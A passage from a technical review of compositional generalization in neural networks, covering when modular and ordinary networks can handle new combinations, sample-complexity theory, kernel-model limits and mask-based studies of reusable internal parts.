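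Their theorem requires something close to connected support, meaning that gradual changes can turn any image in the training set into any other without leaving the set. Otherwise slot 1 might hold the first object in one group of images and the second object in another, just as the six-module student could store two groups of modules in different orders. Their experiments tested whether the network separated objects in familiar kinds of images, but not whether it could handle new combinations.

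### Other conditions for recombination

Several more recent papers focus on what each component receives as input. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that a network that gave the right output for an input in training will give it again for the same input in a test, and extends this reasoning to networks with several components. It is hard to ensure that each component still receives familiar inputs in a new combination, and Bahdanau and colleagues' chains of modules did not ensure this.

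*Learning by Analogy* (2025) applies a similar idea to the process that produces the data. A model can handle "peacock eating rice" if it has learned the relevant mechanism from another example, like "chicken eating rice". The fewer things each mechanism depends on, the more likely some training example has covered them. This makes the old argument about sparse mechanisms precise, but the benefit exists only where real mechanisms are sparse. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) examines when language models can recover hidden modules of reasoning from written solutions and use them in new combinations.

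In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what must be true of a network that already generalizes. They considered images with $k$ yes-or-no properties and a simple linear readout trained on only $1 + k$ combinations: a starting combination and, for each property, one that differs from it only in that property. For ten properties, that is 11 combinations out of 1,024. For the readout to work on all combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever such set it was trained on, the network must represent an image as a sum of one vector per property, with the directions for different properties at right angles. Uselis and colleagues found that widely used image models such as CLIP have this structure only in part, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

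## How much data modular and monolithic networks need

The theorems about support specify which combinations training has to include. They assume that the learner fits those combinations perfectly and don't specify how many examples that takes. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs for a monolithic network but doesn't grow for a modular network on a modular task.

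### A network treated as a linear model

The argument replaces the network with a simpler model that outputs a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. The target function uses infinitely many features, but the model can adjust the weights of only the first $p$, where $p$ is the network's number of parameters. Training finds the smallest weights among those that best fit $n$ examples.

The number of inputs, $m$, enters through an assumption about how much of the target lies beyond the network's reach. If $c$ is the total variance of the target, the part that the first $p$ features miss is

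$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}},$$

where $\Omega$ is a constant greater than 1. As $m$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the network misses nearly everything. Boopathy and colleagues justify this form by counting free parameters. A function of $m$ inputs needs a value everywhere in an $m$-dimensional space, and the volume of that space grows exponentially with $m$. Under their assumption, the target has roughly $\Omega^{2m}$ free parameters.

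For a single output and more examples than parameters, the expected test loss is

$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

Extra examples bring the factor in brackets down to 1 but can't reduce the missed part. Only more parameters can do that, and the network then needs more examples to determine them. The number of examples needed therefore rises with the number of parameters, which grows very rapidly with $m$.

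To check the formula, Boopathy and colleagues trained fully connected networks on sums of sine waves, each running along a random direction in a space of up to nine dimensions. With fitted values of 1.57 for $\Omega$ and 1.15 for $c$, the formula reproduced the main trends, including a jump in test loss where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. The trained networks did worse than predicted when data was scarce, probably because training didn't reach the best fit. The paper's plot of exponential growth in the number of examples needed is less convincing, because it uses a target test loss of 1.2. With the fitted constants, a network that always outputs zero would do better than that, with a loss of 1.15.

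### From ten inputs to two

Now suppose the target is a sum of $k$ simpler functions:

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^\top x).$$

Each $U_j$ reduces the $m$ inputs to $b$ numbers, and $y_j$ depends only on those. A score based on ten measurements might be a sum of parts that each depend on two weighted averages of the measurements. The modular network has the same form, with one small network per module and its own estimate of each $U_j$. The derivation has four steps:

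1. It treats each module as linear in its parameters, which are the $mb$ numbers that set its directions and the weights that set its function.
2. It adds up the modules. The linearized modules all use the same features, so their weights merge into one list and the number of modules drops out.
3. Each module's function has only $b$ inputs, so the missed part becomes $c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-b}}$.
4. The direction parameters add nothing to the missed part, provided that $p$ is greater than $mb$.

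With more examples than parameters, the loss formula is the same as before except that $b$ replaces $m$. The table shows the difference for $m = 10$ and $b = 2$. These figures come from putting the fitted constants into the formulas, not from measurements of trained networks.

| | Monolithic, $m = 10$ | Modular, $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the missed part | 0.011 | 0.41 |
| Share missed with 10,000 parameters | 90% | 2.4% |
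| Loss with 110,000 examples, as a share of $c$ | 99% | 2.6% |
| Parameters needed to miss only half | about $10^{27}$ | about 5 |

The loss is independent of $m$ only when there are more examples than parameters. With fewer examples, it includes the term $mb(1 - n/p)$, which grows linearly with $m$. In the illustration, a network with half as many examples as parameters would have an extra loss of 10, and doubling the number of inputs would double that. This case is important because large networks often have more parameters than examples. Even in the favourable case, the number of examples must eventually grow with $m$, because $n$ has to exceed $p$ and $p$ has to exceed $mb$, though linear growth is still far better than exponential growth.

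### What the comparison assumes

The monolithic formula is for a generic target function of $m$ inputs, while the modular formula is for a target that is a sum of functions of $b$ inputs. The theory doesn't derive how a monolithic network would perform on the modular target. Only the sine wave experiments test that case, and they cover a small range of $m$.

A bigger problem is that the theory fixes the features in advance. This is a fair description of very wide networks trained from a standard starting point, because their weights barely change. Such a network behaves like a kernel model, which bases its predictions on fixed similarities between inputs. But ordinary training also changes the features, which can matter a lot for targets like these. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a function that depends on a single projection of the input. With far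 fewer than $m^{\ell+1}$ examples, a linearized network learns only the best degree-$\ell$ polynomial approximation, whereas an ordinary network trained by gradient descent can often learn the function efficiently.

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, studied a sum of $K$ such functions, which is nearly the modular target with $b = 1$. They proved that an ordinary two-layer network can learn this sum by gradient descent from about $K m^{r-1}$ examples, while linearized networks need about $m^q$. The functions are polynomials of degree $q$, and $r$ is the lowest degree in their expansion in Hermite polynomials, a standard set for Gaussian data. With $m = 100$ inputs, $K = 10$ functions, $r = 3$ and $q = 5$, the counts are 100,000 and 10 billion, ignoring constants. During training, different neurons line up with different directions, so the network learns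 the division without designed modules.

The proof assumes that the directions are nearly perpendicular and that the two layers are trained one after the other. The number of examples still grows with $m$, so a network that already had the right directions could do better. But the growth is polynomial, which suggests that much of the exponential gap comes from linearizing the monolithic network rather than from its lack of modules. An additive target can still be hard to learn. Oko and colleagues also proved lower bounds for a broad class of algorithms. Under these bounds, the required precision can grow as any power of the number of inputs if the polynomials are complicated enough.

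Linearization can be misleading for deep targets too, as Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) show in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*. Their example is a zigzag function in which every layer doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers of two units each produce 512 peaks. Because the function oscillates rapidly, a kernel model needs on the order of $4^L$ examples for $L$ layers, or about a million for ten. With the best possible method, the number needed grows only polynomially with $L$. Gradient descent can't find the zigzag either once the function has more than a few layers, so this example doesn't show that real networks do better than kernels. They show this with a parity task, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few relevant inputs are on. An ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude below the kernel's.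 On smooth targets the kernel did as well or better.

The remaining assumption is that the target has the same form as the network, a sum of module outputs. The modules for visual questions don't fit this assumption because one module's output becomes another's input. Boopathy and colleagues expect similar benefits for networks with learned routing if each module receives only a few inputs, but they don't prove this, and routing adds the risk of collapse.

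### Finding the directions before training

The theory gives the number of examples needed to fit the right division once the network can represent it. Finding the division may take far more. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* estimates how many for a task where each of $D$ outputs depends on a different one of $D$ inputs. To discover this, a learner that could also learn any other function has to verify that changing input 2 doesn't affect output 1, and so on for every pair. That takes roughly $D$ examples close together in all $D$ dimensions. If one dimension needs $s$ examples, discovery needs on the order of $D s^D$, even with a training penalty that favours modules. With ten examples per dimension and four dimensions, that is about 40,000. A learner that already knew the division could learn the task from about ten, because every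 example is informative about all four functions.

Boopathy and colleagues reduce the cost by assuming more. Their learning rule takes for granted that the target is a sum of functions of projections, and only searches for the projections. For any candidate directions, it considers the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. The squared size of those weights is

$$y^\top K^{-1} y,$$

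where $y$ lists the training outputs and $K$ is a matrix of similarities between training inputs, as measured along the candidate directions. Good directions should make this number small.

A simplified example with two training points shows why. The input (0, 0) has the output 0, the input (1, 0.1) has the output 1, and the similarity between points at distance $\Delta$ is $e^{-\Delta^2/2}$. Along the first coordinate, the points are 1 apart and $y^\top K^{-1} y$ is about 1.6. Along the second, the value is about 100, because the function has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1. The rule therefore selects the first coordinate, which has the smaller value.

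For each module, the full method starts from different random directions and lowers $y^\top K^{-1} y$ by gradient descent. It then trains the whole network in the usual way, including the directions. Results were much worse when the directions stayed fixed after the first stage. With the further training, the network did nearly as well on the sine task as one given the true directions, a form of oracle decomposition, and slightly better when there were few inputs. The designer still has to choose a similarity measure that suits the structure of the task.

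### Sine waves and photographs

On the sine task, modular networks beat a monolithic network only when this rule set their initial weights. Even then, they needed more examples as the number of inputs grew, contrary to the theory. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing modular networks in high dimensions.

In a nonlinear variant, each module depends on the input's distance from a particular point. With five inputs and 1,000 examples, the test loss was 1.302 for the monolithic network, 0.555 for the randomly initialized modular network and 0.393 for the modular network with the rule. Here modules helped even without the rule. The rule's contribution is uncertain, because the difference of 0.162 between the two modular networks is about the size of its standard error over five runs.

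In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input is a row of small photographs from ten classes, and the network has to classify every photograph. The table shows the percentage that each network classified correctly when there were six photographs per input. In one test, the class combinations never occurred in training. In others, the training images had random noise but the test images were clean.

| Test | Monolithic | Modular | Modular with the rule |
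|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.92 | 45.66 | 50.49 |
| Unseen class combinations | 42.56 | 45.26 | 49.90 |
| Training noise of 1 | 39.47 | 43.07 | 46.95 |
| Training noise of 3 | 31.75 | 34.71 | 34.67 |
| Training noise of 10 | 21.76 | 24.31 | 24.41 |

Boopathy and colleagues present the second row as evidence that their method generalizes to new combinations, but the monolithic network generalizes to them too. Unseen combinations lower each network's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points compared with the ordinary test, in which about 63% of the combinations should have occurred in training. The modular networks' lead is almost the same in both rows, so it seems to come from better recognition of individual photographs. One likely reason is that all the modules share the same weights, so what a module learns about cats in one position applies to the other five. The monolithic network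 has to learn to recognize cats separately in each position.

Modules didn't make the networks more robust to noise either. As noise rose from zero to a level of 3, the monolithic network lost 11.2 points, the plain modular network 11.0 and the network with the rule 15.8. At that level, the rule no longer had an advantage over random initialization.

A network with the right modular structure can still learn the wrong function. In the 2025 work on noise-motivated regularisation, modular networks learned a bell-shaped function from training inputs whose two coordinates always had the same sign. Most extended it correctly to opposite signs, but 2 or 3 of the 20 runs found a different function that fitted the training data equally well. In those runs, the modules output $x^2$ for positive inputs and $-x^2$ for negative ones, up to scaling, and the next part of the network ignored the sign of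 the total. This gives the right answer when the signs agree, but at (0.5, −0.5), in the simplest version of this solution, the two outputs cancel and the network returns 1, the height of the peak, instead of 0.37.

### Functions built from small pieces

A related theory covers compositionally sparse functions, a much broader class than sums. A compositionally sparse function is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these simpler functions grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) is an early review of the argument that deep networks can exploit this structure. It also describes how training on several tasks with shared parts spreads the work of learning those parts across the tasks.

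Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare how many parameters networks need to approximate such a function of $m$ inputs to an accuracy of $\epsilon$. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\epsilon^{-m}$, but a deep network that mirrors the function's structure needs about $m\,\epsilon^{-2}$. With ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters against 1,000, again ignoring constants. They also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, because a circuit of simple gates can compute it.

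That result is of limited use because it covers all efficiently computable functions, including those that cryptographers design to be hard to infer from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every compositionally sparse function from inputs and outputs alone. Learning becomes feasible if each of the simpler functions has its own training data, for example when written solutions show the intermediate steps. This is close to an oracle decomposition, since somebody has already divided the task.

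Earlier guarantees also required fewer parameters than examples, which excludes most large networks. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, remove this limit by measuring a network by the size of its weights instead of their number. In their bounds, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each simpler function, not to the whole function. This resembles the step from $m$ to $b$, but it applies to general deep networks that aren't divided into modules by design. To support the bounds, they construct a network by joining small subnetworks, one for each simpler function. Like Redhardt and colleagues' bound on the number of neurons, this construction shows that an ordinary network can contain a good solution, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

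Do and colleagues tested this with networks that people had already evolved by repeatedly picking the images they liked. These networks draw pictures such as a skull or a butterfly from reusable parts. When the researchers kept the wiring but reset most of the weights and trained them by gradient descent, the reusable parts only partly returned, although a fully compositional solution was known to exist. Removing neurons that duplicated others helped, but cutting the same number of weights by standard methods did not. The study's score measures how often the picture stays recognizable after a change to one weight, so it isn't a direct test of generalization to new combinations.

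### New combinations with fixed features

Linearized theory has its uses when the question is which combinations a network can handle. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models whose inputs have separate components, such as an action and an object. After training, the output for a pair is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

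The last term lets the model memorize any pair in the training set, but it is zero for unseen pairs. So on new combinations, the model can only add up one number per component.

This is enough for some tasks but not for others. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and the model has to tell whether two items belong to the same group. The pairs A–C and D–F should score high, and A–F and D–C should score low. But if all four pairs are new, the model scores each one by adding one number per item, so the two matching pairs have the same total score as the two non-matching pairs. More training on other pairs can't change this. With three or more components, the model can also use smaller combinations that it saw in training, which lets it solve some tasks where one component determines which of the others matters.

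Even addition goes slightly wrong. Take the robot-arm training set that pairs every object with action 1 and every action with object 1, which is enough for a learner that treats outputs as sums. A kernel model splits the credit between the components and the memorized pairs, and then loses the memorized share on new pairs. If the values average zero in the full set and in the part that training pairs with everything, Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the model's answers on new pairs equal the true sums multiplied by

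$$\frac{wS}{1 + (w-2)S},$$

where $w$ is the number of values of each component that training pairs with everything, and $S$ measures how strongly the features represent single components instead of whole pairs. For $w = 1$ and $S = 0.4$, the factor is 2/3, so a true sum of 6 comes out as 4. With $w = 4$ it rises to 0.89. Greater depth can make matters worse. In the limit of infinitely many layers, random ReLU networks represent only whole combinations and become lookup tables.

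Fully trained convolutional networks and vision transformers also gave answers that were too small on an image version of the addition task, and the error shrank when training covered more pairs, as the theory predicted. So the theory can predict the behavior of ordinary networks well on additive tasks, though it underestimates them where they need to learn new features. It also shows that a model restricted to adding one value per component doesn't give sums that are too small, but can't fit even the training data for the matching task.

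*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* extends this kind of analysis from the end of training to the whole of training. It derives exact learning curves for shallow linear networks and computes them numerically for deeper ones, using artificial worlds whose relations combine by addition. The same learning process can lead to lasting failure, gradual improvement or sudden success on new combinations, depending on how the training facts fit together.

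## Whether ordinary networks form reusable parts inside

Oko and colleagues proved that the neurons of an ordinary network can divide up a target that is a sum of simpler functions. To find out whether training produces such divisions on other tasks, researchers need a way to detect parts that nobody designed. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for such parts among individual weights. They tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights each time it performs the same function (reuse).

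Generalizing to new combinations depends mostly on reusing parts. A network with a single part for multiplication can apply it to any numbers that reach it. If the network has one multiplier for $a \times b$ and another for $(c + d) \times e$, it has to learn each from separate examples.

### Finding a subnetwork with a mask

Csordás and colleagues first train a network in the usual way and freeze its weights. They then choose one function, such as addition, and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Weight $w_i$ has a mask value $b_i$, which is 1 with a probability that depends on an adjustable score $l_i$. Training changes only the scores, to minimize

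$$L(b \odot w) + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}.$$

The first term is the error on the chosen function when each weight is multiplied by its mask value. The second term pushes all the scores down, so only the weights needed for the function keep high scores. The choice to keep or remove a weight has no gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above 0.5. It never rescales a weight, because rescaling could change what the network computes instead of showing what it already computes.

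Inverting the mask removes the selected weights and keeps all the others. If a function has weights of its own, this should destroy that function and leave the other functions intact.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

In the first test, a network had to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation, and both operations used the same input and output units. In the second test, the network had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. Csordás and colleagues tried a feedforward network, which passes its input once through a series of layers, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after they removed the weights selected for one operation. Guessing would get about 1% right.

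| Task | Network | Weights removed | Same operation | Other operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |
| Two additions | Feedforward | First addition | 20 | 94 |
| Two additions | LSTM | First addition | 2 | 100 |

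Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network answered 99% of multiplication problems with the sum, so those weights had specialized in addition. But removing either operation's weights also hurt performance on the other. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle layers.

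The two identical additions, by contrast, hardly depended on each other. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both pairs, but it learned addition separately for each. When Csordás and colleagues copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, the layers in between received both pairs in the same form. The masks then showed almost complete sharing. In these networks, sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they performed the same operation.

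A test with handwritten digits gave a similar result. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 tasks in sequence, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. They froze the weights each task used and gave every task a new first layer. That layer could have undone the shuffling, which would have let the network reuse all its later weights. But the tasks shared less than 20% of their later weights until the network ran out of unused ones. Sharing rose considerably when previously used weights started with a higher probability of being selected than unused ones, but a designer rarely knows in advance which weights a new task should reuse.

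Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring $c$ and $d$ to the same place and in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send the result to a different output. Ordinary weights transform data as they move it, and the networks seemed to have trouble learning to deliver different data in the same form. In the modular networks of earlier sections, a designer supplied the means of routing.

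### Commands that share their rules

SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, tests whether this lack of reuse affects how networks handle new combinations. A network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own but includes other commands in combinations, and the test uses combinations that contain "jump". Ordinary networks generally fail this test.

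The networks might fail on "jump twice" because they have a reusable rule for "twice" but don't recognize "jump" as the kind of word it applies to. To test whether this was the only reason, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all commands, including combinations with "jump". They then trained masks on the restricted training set. If one set of weights handled "twice" for every verb, the mask should have kept it, because "walk twice" depends on it too. But accuracy on the combinations with "jump" dropped sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks recognized patterns in which JUMP was the right output instead of applying a general rule.

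The result is weaker evidence about "twice" than about "jump". The mask had to preserve JUMP only for the one-word command, and the penalty favored removing any output weight not needed for that command, so the network could still have had a common part for repetition. The masked networks also did better on the test than networks trained only on the restricted set, so some of what they had learned about combinations survived the masking.

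Masks trained on easy problems from a mathematics dataset also lost accuracy on harder problems that follow the same rules. In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered for only one class. Removing them cut a small network's accuracy on that class by 40% to 60%, with little effect on other classes.

### Subroutines within one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar method. In one of their tasks, a network receives four images, each containing two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. The network could learn a template for the whole arrangement, or it could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers.

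Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to find weights within a network that could detect "inside" alone. They then tested those weights on two kinds of problem. The odd image broke only the rule about being inside in the first kind, and only the rule about touching in the second. If the network has a separate part for "inside", that part should do better on the first kind, and removing it should harm the network's performance more on that kind. They found this pattern in many of the image networks and in BERT-Small, a small language model that had to check whether words agreed in number. All the networks they analysed had solved the full task almost perfectly.

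The pattern wasn't universal. In a task that combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, the network had a compact part for touching but seemed to spread its handling of number more widely. Three of the results were no clearer than those from networks with random weights. Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made its parts more consistently separate, but pretraining didn't have this effect in the image tasks.

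The two studies mostly answer different questions. Lepori and colleagues tested whether different subroutines use different weights, which is close to what Csordás and colleagues call specialization. Both studies found some specialization. Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether a network uses the same weights for "inside" in two different tasks, and they point out that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a general "repeat" subroutine in SCAN. Neither study settles whether separate subroutines help networks handle new combinations, which Lepori and colleagues list as a question for future work.

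The two studies also trained their masks differently. Csordás and colleagues trained each mask on part of the network's original training set, so it only had to preserve an existing ability. Lepori and colleagues trained theirs on a new task, detecting whether one shape was inside another, regardless of whether they touched. Training a mask can produce some ability even in a network with random weights, so Lepori and colleagues' comparison with random networks is important.

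### How far to trust the masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes a more general objection to learned masks, which is that they are trained only with weights fully present or fully absent. If a weight plays no part in a function, partly removing it should also do no harm. Suppose two weights contribute 3 and −3 to the same unit. Removing both changes nothing, so a mask can discard them as irrelevant, although removing only one would change the unit's value by 3. The remaining subnetwork gives the right answers but may not be the mechanism the full network uses.

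Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only some of a network's layers. In most cases accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the masked layers still worked much as before. The exception was the large feedforward network in the two-additions task, though a smaller version behaved like the others. The large network also seemed to contain several redundant ways to add. With its input and output layers left whole, it still got about 90% of both sums right even when the intermediate weights selected for either sum were removed. Describing it as two separate adders may therefore be too simple.

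In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) masked activations (the values that units pass on) instead of weights and found more overlap. They trained a transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or repeating its last symbol. When they compiled some of these operations into transformers by hand, the method recovered exactly the right neurons. In the trained model, the circuits for several operations could also copy strings, which is a large part of what those operations do. Combining two circuits sometimes produced abilities that neither had alone.

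This looks like reuse, but all ten operations had the same input and output format, which is the situation where Csordás and colleagues also found sharing. The original model had also learned combinations of the operations in training. *CircuitTree* (2026) joined separately extracted circuits into a system that transcribes syllables. The system was 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran independently, so the circuits interfered little with one another. However, the researchers decided how to arrange them, much as designers did for module networks.

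### A transformer with one adder

If routing is the obstacle, an architecture with a separate mechanism for moving data, such as attention, should reuse parts more easily. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums such as "b = 17, b + 19", modulo 59. The numbers could appear directly or through variables. The training data excluded about 30% of number pairs in every form and never used certain variables in certain positions in the sum.

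The transformer got 99.4% of the left-out number pairs right and 99.6% of the cases with variables in new positions. Its solution has three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, while the final position picks up the two terms of the sum.
2. In the second layer, attention matches the variable names and brings the assigned numbers to the final position. A number that appears directly in the sum goes to the same place.
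3. The units after the second attention step add the two numbers.

The state just before the third step was nearly the same for 3 + 4 as for a sum of two variables with the values 3 and 4. When Exoo and colleagues ran the adding part alone on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. This kind of reuse was missing from the two-additions task, and here it arose without anyone designing a module for addition.

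Routing was still slower to learn than addition. The transformer could add before it could look up variables, and for thousands of training steps after it had learned both, it failed whenever one particular variable came second in the sum. Another training run had the same problem with a different variable. Reuse also required varied data. The transformer generalized to new sums of plain numbers only if training covered at least about a quarter of all pairs. It handled all two-variable sums only if training included at least one two-variable sum for every five sums without variables. The detailed analysis of the mechanism rests on a single training run.

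The task also has only one sum per problem, always at the same depth in the network. Csordás and colleagues pointed out that a standard transformer can use one multiplier for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$, because it can compute them in the same layer. For $a \times b \times c$ it needs a second multiplier in a later layer, since the second product depends on the first. A transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly doesn't need the second multiplier. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studied such models on questions that require two facts in succession, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. The researchers disrupted the first part of a question, restored the network's original activations at one point, and measured how far the final answer recovered. Their results suggest that later passes can find the second fact using the same stored knowledge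 as the first pass.

### An index that predicts generalization

These studies look inside one kind of network at a time. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi compared four kinds of transformer: a standard one, one that repeats its layers, one with a component for comparing items, and one with designed modules. They tested these networks on SCAN and on COGS, in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. In results that An and Du cite in the paper discussed below, standard transformers scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence in COGS but only 16–35% on new ones.

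Their Compositional Modularity Index measures how consistently a network's internal states respond when one component of the input changes. They estimate it by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and measures the effect. For example, if replacing "walk" with "jump" has much the same internal effect in "walk twice" as in "walk left", the network treats the verb as a separate part. The index measures how well the network separates information, not weights, so a network could score well without modules in the sense used so far. This kind of separation is closer to the one in Uselis and colleagues' finding that networks generalize when they represent an image as a sum of vectors, one for each property.

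Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that if the index on the training data is at least $M_0$, the extra error on new combinations is at most proportional to $1 - M_0$, apart from statistical terms. The strength of this guarantee depends on the constant of proportionality. With an index of 0.9, a constant of 1 limits the extra error to 10 percentage points, while a constant of 10 raises the limit to 100 points, which allows complete failure.

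The index correlated with accuracy on new combinations at $r = 0.94$, with a reported p-value below 0.000001. Under the usual test, a p-value that low at this correlation requires at least 14 data points. Four architectures and two benchmarks give only eight averages, for which the p-value would be about 0.0005. Each architecture must therefore have contributed several points, perhaps from different runs or stages of training. These points aren't independent evidence about architectures, because any other difference between the four designs affects all the points from the same design. For instance, the transformer with designed modules might have both a higher index and better accuracy for some third reason. To show that the index itself matters, an experimenter would have to raise it within one architecture and see whether accuracy rose too.

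### Changing the structure directly

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) applies a related measure to commands like those in SCAN. This measure, "homomorphism error", is low if the network's state for "jump twice" can be predicted from its state for "jump" using one learned operation for "twice". Adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training commands raised the error and lowered accuracy on new commands from about 47% to 42%. Across the different numbers of added words, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy.

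An and Du then added a penalty on the error to the training loss. Accuracy improved, with $p = 0.023$ over five random starting points. This is an intervention, but it's doubtful that it changed the right thing. For a modifier such as "twice", with state $h_m$, and a verb with state $h_e$, the penalty is

$$\left\lVert g_m(h_e, h_m) - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_e + h_m) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $g_m$ is the learned operation. The target is just the average of the two inputs to $g_m$, so an operation that averages them would bring the penalty to zero in any network, however it represents commands. The improvement may therefore come from some other effect, such as smaller activations. The test commands also contained 5 to 12 actions, after training on commands with at most two, so the experiment tested greater length as well as recombination.

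A penalty on the weights can make an ordinary network more specialized. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at once, with a penalty on the total absolute size of its weights. They scored each important weight by how concentrated its influence was on one of the five tasks. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer stayed largely shared across tasks. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, had much less effect.

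Shi and colleagues also reconnected the extracted parts to compute $a(a+b)$ without further training. This shows that the parts can be rearranged, but because the network had already learned that formula, it doesn't show that the network would have handled a new formula better.

Sparse weights don't always lead to a simpler division of work, either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation, similar to the gap Béna and Goodman found between structure and function. Different measures of internal structure also gave different results for which image classes had changed, with correlations between eight pairs of measures ranging from −0.13 to 0.21 across 100 classes.

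Even a well-understood circuit may be of limited use outside the data that produced it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that start to generalize only long after they have fitted their training data. It found that a particular internal reasoning path and high accuracy on unseen cases could each appear without the other, depending on the data. Even a fully developed circuit transferred only to a limited extent when the networks had to take in new knowledge.

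## Ordinary networks trained on many combinations

Several of the ordinary networks that failed on new combinations had trained on only a few combinations, or on data that allowed a shortcut. Redhardt and colleagues tested whether networks without designed modules succeed when training covers many more combinations. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that compositional generalization doesn't need designed modules.

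The networks were multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Most had four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Each network received two lists of numbers side by side, an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the correct output. No network had weights reserved for any part of a task.

The tasks came from a version of the hyperteacher, which makes a small network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs by summing at most $K$ of $M$ stored weight matrices, each scaled by a strength between 0.5 and 1. The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks from training. Every training step used new inputs, so the networks had a limited number of combinations to learn from but no shortage of examples.

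### More combinations and larger networks

Performance on held-out tasks improved with more modules in total, more modules per task and a smaller share of tasks held out. When the held-out share stays the same, a larger family of tasks also provides more training tasks. Suppose every task uses exactly three modules and training covers half the combinations. With 8 modules, training has 28 combinations and each module appears in about 10 of them. With 32 modules, it has 2,480 combinations and each module appears in about 230. Training on each module in more combinations should make the network more likely to learn the module itself.

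Redhardt and colleagues counted a network as successful if its $R^2$ on held-out tasks was above 0.95. The number of training tasks needed for this grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. They take this to mean that their networks can meet the definition of compositional generalization, which rules out exponential growth in $K$. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that, because the number of training tasks could grow more slowly than the total and still be exponential in $K$. For example, if a network with 16 modules needed the square root of $M^K$ tasks, it would need 64 tasks for three parts and 4,096 for six.

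Given enough data, wider and deeper networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorize the training tasks. Training on more tasks also helped when the hyperteacher's small network had three hidden layers, which made the tasks harder. A small transformer needed fewer training tasks than the perceptrons.

### Six ways to describe a task

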